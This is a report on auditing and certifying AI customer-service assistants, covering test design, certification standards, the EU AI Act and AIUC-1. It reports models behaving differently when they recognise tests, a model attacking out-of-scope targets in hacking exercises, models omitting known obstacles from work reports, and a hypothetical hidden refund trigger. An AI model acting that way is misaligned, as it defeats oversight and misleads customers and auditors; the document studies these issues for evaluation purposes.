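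Small differences in instructions can matter just as much when an assistant has tools. For the GPT-6 Astra card, Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A returns assistant has very different tools and tasks, so the size of the effect won't transfer, but the example shows why testing a copy with slightly different instructions is a poor substitute for testing the real system.

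An auditor can measure how realistic the test conversations are. For the same card, OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with simulated tools and a new final step from the model, then had another model pick out the real transcript from each pair. The judge picked GPT-6 Astra's replay as the original 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation. A private auditor could mix simulated returns conversations with real ones and ask staff to separate them. If staff can do so nearly every time, the simulated customers are probably tidier than real ones.

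### Models that recognise tests

If a person can tell a test from a real conversation, a model may be able to as well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial model families did best within its family.

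This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, since a model that can't do this is unlikely to spot a test unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Their transcripts also leaned towards coding sessions and standard benchmarks, which may be easier to recognise than a chat about headphones.

A model can also process test prompts differently from real ones without mentioning the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. In each model, a simple mathematical test on those calculations distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model had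 noticed it was being tested. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. The internal signal doesn't prove recognition either, because the test prompts also differed from the real ones in style and subject.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The clearest public evidence concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one set of automated tests, and Anthropic reported that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, misconduct increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The awareness therefore accounted for only part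 of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent explanation, that noticing a test reminds the model of its principles.

Newer models mention tests more often. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and according to the model's card, its reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the share was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and because its testing lasted three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model either way. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, the share was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from several models, so the difference is not purely an effect of the simulation.

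OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, continues the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz infers that, unless something changes, future versions will always be aware of it. He may be right, but an increase between two releases is not enough to establish that.

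Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the AI Security Institute could not tell how much this influenced the model's attacks. If the model attacked only when it correctly concluded that no real system was at risk, the exercises would overstate the danger.

### Ordinary clauses and clauses about misconduct

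For most customer-service clauses, a model recognizing that it is being tested is a minor concern. The returns assistant gives wrong answers mainly because it fetches an old page or miscounts the days. Recognizing a test would not correct the page, though it might make the model more careful.

If the assistant recognises 41% of the test conversations, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves normally in the rest, a run of 300 conversations without a failure gives about as much information as 177. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. That is enough to fail the late-returns clause, though the correction for questions that share a template is larger. If the assistant recognised 95% of the tests, only 15 conversations would count and the bound would be about 18%. Both cases assume the worst about how recognition changes behaviour. The 41% also comes from scenarios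 about sabotage, where a test is probably easier to spot than in a routine chat about returns.

Clauses about misconduct are different, because an assistant that recognises a test could change the behaviour being tested. Examples are a clause that the assistant never hides a failed action from the customer, or never opens an order it has no reason to see. A clean result on such a clause deserves much less confidence. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because the model so often stated that it was under test. An auditor of assistants should be equally willing to report a misconduct clause as unresolved.

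Some clauses lie between these two kinds. The GPT-6.2 card also reports, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A shop's assistant might, for example, tell a customer that a refund is on its way after the refund tool returned an error. The auditor can check such a clause against the tool's records, in real conversations as well as in tests, without working out what the model had noticed.

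### A hidden trigger

A thought experiment shows the limits of testing by conversation. Suppose an engineer building the returns assistant wanted an easy way to try out the refund tool, so they added a shortcut that makes the assistant approve any refund if a message contains a particular six-character code. The engineer left the company and nobody removed the shortcut. In every other conversation, the assistant behaves perfectly.

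There are about 2.2 billion possible codes of six letters and digits. If an auditor sent 160,000 queries, as many as Verify AI sent to the road-safety chatbot, each with a different random code, the chance of hitting the right one would be about 1 in 13,600. The auditor would almost certainly report no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be correct for the customers it described, since none of them knows the code. If someone then posted the code on a discount forum, many customers would be using an untested input within a day, even though the assistant had not changed.

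Unlike the frequency of a rare random failure, how often such a trigger is used depends on who knows about it. Running more test conversations helps auditors find random failures but hardly helps them find the trigger. Inspection helps much more, because an auditor who can read the system prompt and the software around the model would probably find the trigger in an hour.

Inspection is far less useful if the trigger is in the model itself, because training has spread the behaviour across billions of numbers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Zanbaghi and colleagues detected deliberately planted hidden behaviours from changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew there was something to find. An auditor who has seen only the altered model may have no earlier answers to compare.

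A trigger could be a code, a date, a customer's name or a phrase in a document that the assistant retrieves. Any conversation that looks real would be a trigger for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. No number of problem-free test conversations can rule out a hidden trigger, though there is no evidence that commercial customer-service assistants commonly contain them, and a shop has more likely problems to spend its money on.

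### Version records and retest triggers

A version record is a partial remedy that lets the shop check that customers still use the assistant the auditor tested. The shop can automatically compare its current instructions, documents, tools and filters with the record every night, but for the model it has to rely on the supplier's label. Abraham and Bucknall found one better arrangement at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a user can later confirm that the version is identical. This shows that the other suppliers could do more.

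Choosing a snapshot instead of an alias prevents planned updates only until the supplier retires the snapshot. The shop then has to move to another version, whether or not it has tested one.

A record is useful only if a change leads to a new test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for model suppliers: a marked change in abilities or refusals, a measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts, and any change to a component such as the instructions or filters. Only the marked change would require a full new evaluation, and the others would require disclosure or updated documents. Their numerical thresholds are illustrations. The shop could adapt the idea and put a list like this in its expected-behaviour contract:

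| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Every clause, with new conversations and a new check of the judge |
| The system prompt or a filter | Every clause on the old questions, and new conversations on the subject of the edit |
| A document about returns | Questions about that document, including ones that used to retrieve the page it replaces |
| A tool | The tool's own records, and the clauses on transfers and privacy |
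| The customers: a new language, country or channel | New conversations drawn from that group |
| Nothing that the shop knows of | The old questions, once a month |

The last row catches changes that the supplier doesn't announce. AIUC-1, a private certificate, instead requires retests every quarter. A fixed schedule is simpler to enforce, but an assistant's behavior can change the day after a retest, so a shop would benefit from using both approaches.

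*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes running such tests before an update reaches customers and automatically blocking any update that violates the deployer's standards until someone has reviewed it. This works when the deployer chooses when to change versions. It can't stop a supplier from changing the model behind an alias, although the tests may reveal the change soon afterwards.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update, as an auditor would test a repair, on both old and fresh requests. It also gives a simple measure of drift between an old version and a new one:

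D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request and g is the kind of outcome the version produced, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to staff. If 12 of 400 requests get a different kind of outcome after an update, D is 3%. A person should then read those 12, because some of the changes may be improvements. D misses any change within an answer. If the assistant used to say that customers have 30 days and now says 60, the outcome is "answer" both times and the change doesn't count toward D, so *RADE* pairs D with a check of correctness.

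D also needs a baseline, since an unchanged assistant can answer the same request differently on two occasions. In the 2023 comparison, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by sending identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each. The auditor of the returns assistant should run the 400 requests twice before the update. If those two runs differ on ten requests, 12 differences after the update are weak evidence that the assistant's behaviour changed.

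The auditor's judge can also change over time, because it is often a rented language model. The GPT-4o result concerned a model used as an evaluator. Before comparing a March audit with a June one, the auditor should have the judge regrade some of the March transcripts. If its verdicts have changed, a different failure rate may be due to the judge rather than the assistant.

### Tests through the live channel and samples of real conversations

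An auditor can also test the assistant through the shop's website, as a mystery shopper would. This tests the current model with the real filters and any limit on message length, so it supports the premises about the system and the conditions. It also removes some clues that might let a model recognise a test. But the auditor must use real orders or ones the shop has planted, and staff must reverse any refund the assistant grants. The auditor should also have permission from the deployer and the supplier. Six of the nine suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's study restricted benchmarking or had terms on competing products broad enough to discourage it.

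Reading a random sample of real conversations helps with all four premises, because the users, conditions and assistant are real and nobody is running a test. Suppose the assistant's rate of false promises is normally 0.5%, and a supplier's update raises it to 3%. If the shop reads 300 random conversations about late returns each month and raises an alarm when it finds five or more false promises, it has about a 95% chance of noticing the jump in the first month, and about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal month.

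The sample has to be random. Conversations that end in a complaint are useful for finding faults, but customers who received a refund they weren't owed won't complain, and some who were wrongly refused will leave without complaining. The shop also needs the order records to tell whether an answer was right. Privacy law may limit who can read the transcripts and how long the shop can keep them. The main drawback is that customers have already received the wrong answers by the time anyone reads the transcripts, so sampling can't replace the tests before launch.

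### Incident reports

Staff and customers will come across failures that no sample contains, such as the hidden code. They need a simple way to report them, and the shop needs to save the transcript and the version record before either changes. A public monitor run by the OECD separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), for example, describes harm from that model as plausible but not yet reported. The shop could likewise treat a false promise that cost a customer money as an incident, and one that staff corrected in time as a hazard. Reports of both should go to whoever maintains the contract.

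One reported failure does not refute an audit, since even an assistant that passed fairly will sometimes fail. Someone should repeat the reported conversation perhaps 20 times, with the same order details and assistant version. If the assistant fails once, the reported failure is probably within the rate the shop accepted. If it fails every time, the auditor has found an input the tests missed and should estimate how many customers are likely to send it.

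## Formal certification and what it covers

The shop can keep checking its own assistant, but a business that wants to buy the same assistant from its vendor has to rely on other people's work. Such a buyer will often ask whether the assistant is certified. The buyer learns little from a yes without knowing what the certifier examined, because many of the certificates that vendors display cover the vendor's internal management, not the assistant's replies.

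### Requirements, certifiers and accreditors

In formal certification, a standards organisation publishes requirements. A certification body checks an applicant against them and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks the certification body's competence, methods and impartiality, but does not vouch for the applicants' products.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A vendor can apply for a certificate from the British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes Britain's national standards and also sells certification. UKAS, the British accreditation body, and its Dutch counterpart, the RvA, have both accredited BSI for this standard. BSI was the first certifier to get both accreditations, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*.

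This arrangement removes one weakness of private audits, because the applicant can't drop a requirement it expects to fail. But the applicant still chooses and pays the certifier. The main protections are the accreditation body, which can withdraw its approval, and rules against conflicts of interest. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for example, BSI commits not to provide consultancy and certification to the same client where the two might conflict. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so unaccredited firms can also sell certificates. Buyers should check that the certifier is accredited for the standard named on the certificate.

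### Management systems, products and laboratories

A customer tells the fictional shop's returns assistant that she bought headphones 40 days ago, and it promises her a refund. Management-system certifiers, product certifiers and testing laboratories work under different international standards, and she would learn very different things about that reply from each of them.

| Standard | Who has to follow it | What they vouch for | What this means for the customer's reply |
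|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Certifiers of management systems | An organisation has working procedures for managing its AI | Somebody should be looking for such errors, but the reply may still be wrong |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | A named product meets published requirements | It depends on whether the requirements cover replies, and how many wrong ones they allow |
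| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The results of particular tests | How often the tested version made this mistake in the test conversations |

Print in the Channel's *Ending the AI Wild West* describes ISO/IEC 42006, the newest of these, as the first international standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. BSI's Mark Thirlwell warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose assessments could differ radically in depth. BSI profits when buyers distrust its unaccredited rivals, but the problem is real, because nobody can compare two certificates if each certifier sets its own depth of review. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* adds that the standard covers certification, not the AI systems themselves. It should therefore make certificates more consistent without making them better evidence of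 how an assistant replies.

Product certification could in principle establish much more. It works well for kettles because a manufacturer can have one design certified and then make a million near-identical copies. An assistant, however, may change the week after it is certified. The requirements are also harder to write because no international standard will contain a particular shop's 30-day rule. A standard could instead require an assistant to follow its deployer's written policy in, say, 99% of conversations, but the client would then be writing the rules that decide the result, as in a private audit.

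Of the bodies involved in formal certification, a testing laboratory does the work most like a private auditor's. Its accreditation covers listed types of test, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires its reports to state that the results relate only to the items tested. A laboratory's report on the returns assistant would contain more evidence about refunds than a certificate for the shop's management system, though the report would not itself be a certificate.

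### What Copilot's certificate covers

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management system is the set of policies, objectives and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in the BSI presentation *EN 18286*, summarise the standard as addressing whether the organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly. They note that the organisation can select which of the standard's controls apply to it.

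The shop could probably get this certificate even if its assistant wrongly promised refunds for 5% of late returns, as long as the shop had assessed the risk, set a target, measured the error rate, recorded the results and made someone responsible for reducing it. Without records, the shop would fail even if its assistant were nearly perfect.

The most prominent certified assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams and can draw on a company's own files. It first received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025. An independent auditor checked it again in 2026, found no non-conformities and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. The audit covered governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management.

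Microsoft calls this a recertification, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit. The difference matters because a surveillance audit need not cover the whole system. Certificates for management systems normally last three years. The certifier does a full audit at the start and again before renewal, and makes shorter surveillance visits in the years between.

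A non-conformity is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard, such as leaving a new feature unassessed for risk or not acting on a serious problem that an assessment found. Zero non-conformities means that the auditor found no such failure in the records and interviews it sampled. Copilot may still have given wrong answers, which the auditor did not count.

It also doesn't mean that every procedure worked every time. Suppose an auditor reads ten risk assessments out of several hundred and finds all ten in order. Even if the auditor drew them at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty assessments would be about 26%. Auditors usually choose their samples by judgement, so they can't calculate such a bound. A good auditor may still learn more from ten files chosen where problems are likely than from ten random ones.

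Copilot changed between the two audits. GPT-5 became its default model, and customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude models. Microsoft brought Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, under the same management system, increasing the number of AI systems covered from two to three. It also merged some steps in its internal reviews. After a change of model, an auditor of behaviour would have to test every clause again. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 instead checks whether Microsoft followed its own procedure for such a change, for example by reviewing the new supplier's security and privacy before connecting its models. Continuous certification is therefore not evidence that the assistant's replies stayed the same.

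Suppose an employee asks Copilot how many weeks of parental leave she can take. It finds an old staff handbook on the company's intranet and answers 12, but the current figure is 16. Microsoft may still have met every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, since the outdated handbook belongs to the employer. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* makes customers responsible for hiring an assessor to evaluate their own controls and implementation. Collab365 also notes that the certificate doesn't cover a customer's documents, access permissions or agents.

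The certificate is still some evidence that Microsoft looks for errors. In *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* (Bell, 2025), a Microsoft manager reports that the accounting firm EY examined how Microsoft simulates harms such as unsupported answers, and how it monitors accuracy and misuse in live use. Many vendors can't show a buyer that much. But this is Microsoft's account of a firm it hired, and it includes no error rates. Bell also writes that EY's job was to "evaluate and enhance" Microsoft's practices. Enhancing them is a consultant's work, not a certifier's, so EY may not have issued the certificate. Buyers can check who did on the certificate itself, which Microsoft offers to customers through an online portal.

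### SOC 2 reports

Business software vendors are at least as likely to offer a SOC 2 report. An accountant examines and gives an opinion on a service company's controls, which are the measures it takes to protect its customers' systems and data. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A SOC 2 report is not a certificate, although vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

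For the customer with the headphones, the report could be evidence that few of the vendor's employees can read her conversation. The accountant examines controls even for processing integrity, which sounds closer to the correctness of the reply because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. One such control might require a second engineer to approve each change to the system prompt, and it can work as designed even when that engineer approves a bad prompt.

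In 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, raised doubts about the quality of SOC 2 reports. One of its vice-presidents says in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely too heavily on software platforms that automate much of the work. A firm could then produce the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests for every client, whatever the client does. The AICPA treats such work as failing its professional standards.

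The AICPA relies on peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other accounting firms. In May 2026 it told reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, since a copied report may look fine on its own. If the timetable seems too short or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare about five engagements with one another and with the previous year's reports. The article doesn't estimate how many reports are copied, so it is evidence that the problem is recognised but not that it is widespread.

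Copied work would be especially unhelpful for an AI assistant, because controls written for a payroll service would probably not cover changes to the system prompt or to the documents from which the assistant answers. A buyer can check whether the vendor's report names these changes. The AICPA has announced an offering that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a private certificate built on behavioural tests, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*.

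### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires formal assessment of some AI systems. Most of its obligations fall on the provider, which for an assistant is usually the vendor. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. In some cases a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national government, must take part.

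An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The position is now roughly this:

| Type of system | Who does the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside assessment | A notified body, as part of the product's existing procedure | 2 August 2028 |
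| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied officially recognised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| An ordinary customer-service assistant | Nobody, but transparency duties apply | 2 August 2026 |

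The law requires third-party assessments for only some high-risk systems, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports. Firms that sell assessments may overstate this requirement to buyers. In one slide, Naderi and colleagues tell clients that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

Helping customers with returns is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The returns assistant's main duty is therefore to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the postponement did not affect this duty. An auditor can easily test whether the assistant meets it, and a shop with a disclosure clause in its expected-behaviour contract already has a suitable test.

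An assistant can become high-risk if its use changes. Suppose the shop, now selling in France, lets the same assistant decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, or rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Both are listed as high-risk uses. A deployer that uses an assistant for a high-risk purpose its vendor did not intend can take on the provider's legal duties, including the assessment.

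### What an audit report adds to the file

A vendor that sells a recruitment assistant in the EU must do its own assessment. Its technical documentation must describe how it tested the system, which measures it used and the results, and must include dated and signed test reports. A private audit could supply much of this, such as the version record, the test plan, the transcripts and the rates at which the assistant wrongly rejected qualified applicants from different groups.

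The audit can't replace the procedure, because the Act requires more than good replies. The provider must also manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight, run a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. An auditor who reads 300 transcripts learns little about most of these. The provider, not the auditor, signs the declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it.

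When a notified body is involved, it makes its own decision. Naderi and colleagues explain that it can ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. A careful private audit might reduce this extra work, but the notified body doesn't have to accept the auditor's choice of questions or pass mark. For example, the shop's limit of one false promise in 100 conversations was a commercial decision, and a private contract doesn't determine what level of error the law permits.

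A new European standard, EN 18286, sets out the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities would assume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal duty. On 21 July 2026, Naderi and colleagues noted that the Journal had not yet cited it. BSI published the British edition two days later, and its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says prematurely that the standard provides this "presumption of conformity".

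Vendors of ordinary assistants may seek an EN 18286 certificate anyway. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an assessor could apply about 47% of the clauses unchanged to a system that isn't high-risk and another 37% after reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% lose their content. The standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so a certificate means almost nothing where few requirements apply. A vendor could still learn good habits from the standard without advertising a certificate.

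### BSI's three schemes

According to Biometric Update, BSI announced three assessments on 14 October 2026. They cover high-risk biometric systems, finished applications built on language models, and the management of risks in a particular AI product. BSI, which sells validation, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation. The survey is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that validated tools are better.

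The biometric scheme follows the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies, but BSI is not yet a notified body. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation for this work. Accreditation recognises BSI's competence, but its certificates have no legal force under the Act until a government designates it as a notified body. Until then, the scheme is a pilot that helps companies prepare. The German testing company DEKRA, which has Dutch accreditation for the same three categories, has not announced a designation either.

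The scheme for language-model applications is the closest to a private audit. It covers chatbots, systems that answer from documents and tools that summarise text, with the client's own data, prompts, retrieval and filters in place. Testers can measure whether answers are correct and consistent with the facts, whether the retrieved context is relevant, how toxic the replies are and how good the summaries are. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises testing against "defined, measurable criteria".

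General measures like these would be a reasonable start for the returns assistant. A false refund would count as an incorrect answer if the testers had the right policy and included questions about late returns. But Biometric Update doesn't list over-refusal among the measures. A shop that bought this assessment should ask BSI to report results for its four clauses separately, because an average score for correctness could hide a serious fault in one of them.

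In its *AI Risk Management Assessment*, BSI offers to evaluate how well a client identifies and controls the risks of one product, based on NIST's AI risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. This scheme offers a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. Biometric Update mentions neither for a separate scheme, which gives the client an independent evaluation of the results, strengths and areas for improvement.

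A vendor could therefore display a BSI mark on an assistant whose replies BSI had never scored, while a competitor whose assistant did well in the performance tests would have only a report to show. This is defensible because a certifier can check procedures against published frameworks, and there is no agreed pass mark for a chatbot's accuracy. But a buyer who sees the mark may easily assume that BSI scored the assistant's replies. Biometric Update suggests asking what the certifier assessed, against which requirements, who did the work and for what purposes others will recognise the certificate.

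Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which also calls itself BSI, published a draft framework for assessing AI systems in July 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026). The framework is unrelated to the British company's schemes.

### Accrediting the testers in Singapore

A scheme can vouch for the firms that test assistants rather than certify the assistants themselves. AI Verify Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and expected to open it in the third quarter. In the terms of the international standards, the programme is accreditation because it recognises the competence of a body that assesses others, although newspapers described it as a scheme to "certify" testers.

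The foundation's reason is that businesses can't easily tell a good testing firm from a bad one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considers that a useful start but wants tests that fit the application's tools, data and likely threats. Vulcan had expressed interest in accreditation, as had Knovel Engineering, Resaro and AIDX, which all tested applications in Singapore's sandbox.

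AI Verify Foundation accredits testing firms by checking the services they claim to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's guide for testers. It also looks at each firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. Sound finances don't make a firm better at testing, but they matter to a client that will need a retest next year. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers a documented scope. A firm might be accredited to test hostile prompts but not factual accuracy, so a client should read the scope before hiring.

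The foundation is unusually clear that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that any tested system is completely safe. The foundation also excludes later changes, integration problems and emergent risks, meaning risks that nobody had identified when the parties agreed the scope. This list would be more useful to the shop's customers if every accredited firm had to print it in its own reports.

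The scheme's structural weakness is that the foundation has a reason to be generous with accreditation, because it also introduces accredited firms to possible clients and wants the market to grow. It would help if the foundation published how many applicants it rejects. A client who hires an accredited tester knows that somebody has checked the tester's methods, but the foundation may not read the report on the client's assistant.

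### Britain's choice between people, processes and firms

The British government considered similar questions a year earlier and reached a different conclusion. The science and technology ministry (DSIT)'s *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Outside assurance firms made up a fairly small part of that market. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) sets out the options for improving the quality of their work.

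Certifying people would let firms prove that their staff are qualified, and would give those staff a career path. It depends on good courses, and AI changes so quickly that a syllabus may soon go out of date. For this reason the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body, even though it preferred to begin by certifying people.

Certifying processes would mean checking a particular method, such as a bias audit or performance testing. An auditor of assistants might, for example, get a certificate for how it checks its automated judges against human judgements. This could quickly make methods more consistent and help firms sell abroad. But the cost of certification favours large firms, and the government recalled that the time and expense of approval had put off many firms in cyber security. A fixed method may also become obsolete.

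UKAS, which already assesses whether organisations work competently, impartially and consistently, could accredit audit firms, but it lacks standards to assess them against. The roadmap, as quoted by Wiggin (2025), describes the market as too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations" on their practices and skills. According to Burges Salmon, process certification and accreditation of firms remained longer-term goals.

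Singapore worked around the lack of international standards by using its own guide as the standard. This gives it a working scheme sooner, but accreditation there may mean little to a buyer in Germany. The British argument is stronger for technical testing of applications, where the proposed international standard is still in draft, than for management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 already exist for management systems, and UKAS was developing accreditation for certifiers in that field when the roadmap appeared.

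After the roadmap, the government launched a consortium with BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, in June 2026 to develop the profession, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists BSI and UKAS among the organisations involved. None of the three options alone would show the customer with the headphones whether the reply she received was right.

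### Proposals in the United States

American proposals for outside assessment mostly target the companies that develop the most advanced models, so they would rarely reach an AI assistant used by a shop. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, and warns that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously hard to build. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Schellman would gain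 from stricter rules on who may do the work, but accreditation exists to fill this gap.

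## AIUC-1, a private certificate built on behavioural tests

Schellman was also the first firm authorised to audit for AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents. Agents are assistants that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions. AIUC-1 covers how a vendor manages its AI and requires outsiders to test the product's behaviour every three months. This makes it the clearest case of a private audit turned into a certificate.

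The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the certificate in 2025. Its founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI safety organisations, and it raised $15 million in its first funding round, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it benefits when vendors have to prepare for such audits. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined AIUC's consortium of corporate advisers, argues for the certificate on the grounds that organisations without a standard improvise, usually badly.

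### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the text of the standard, which has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC submitted the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example | Outside tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
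| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority | Hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic replies | Harmful replies, off-topic replies, risks the organisation defines itself |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts | Invented facts, misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyber attacks or for weapons of mass destruction | None |

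Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests of behaviour. The others cover safeguards, policies and records, including three plans for responding to failures. Both requirements on society let the vendor "implement or document" guardrails, so it might meet them with documentation alone.

The six test requirements are short. The one on invented facts reads: "Appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months." Its supporting text calls for qualified testers, a method based on the vendor's own list of risks, and a record of results and fixes. An unofficial copy, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, lists similar contents for the tester's report.

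None of the six requirements sets a minimum number of conversations or a maximum failure rate. If one assistant invents a rule in 5% of its answers and another in 0.1%, both vendors could meet the requirements by hiring a tester, recording the findings and following them up. AIUC may apply its own pass mark when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but these requirements don't state one.

### Who does what

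Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says certification typically takes four to eight weeks. The process starts with deciding which of the vendor's agents to assess. AIUC then compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the vendor fill the gaps. Next, AIUC tests the product with hostile scenarios, and an accredited firm audits the evidence. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

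The accredited firms therefore contribute little of the behavioural evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm that gained full accreditation in November, says its part is to review production code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026). According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant, but AIUC helps the vendor prepare and then tests the result. BSI promises not to combine these roles in its own certification work where they might conflict. Even a scrupulous tester has a reason to hope that a safeguard they advised on works.

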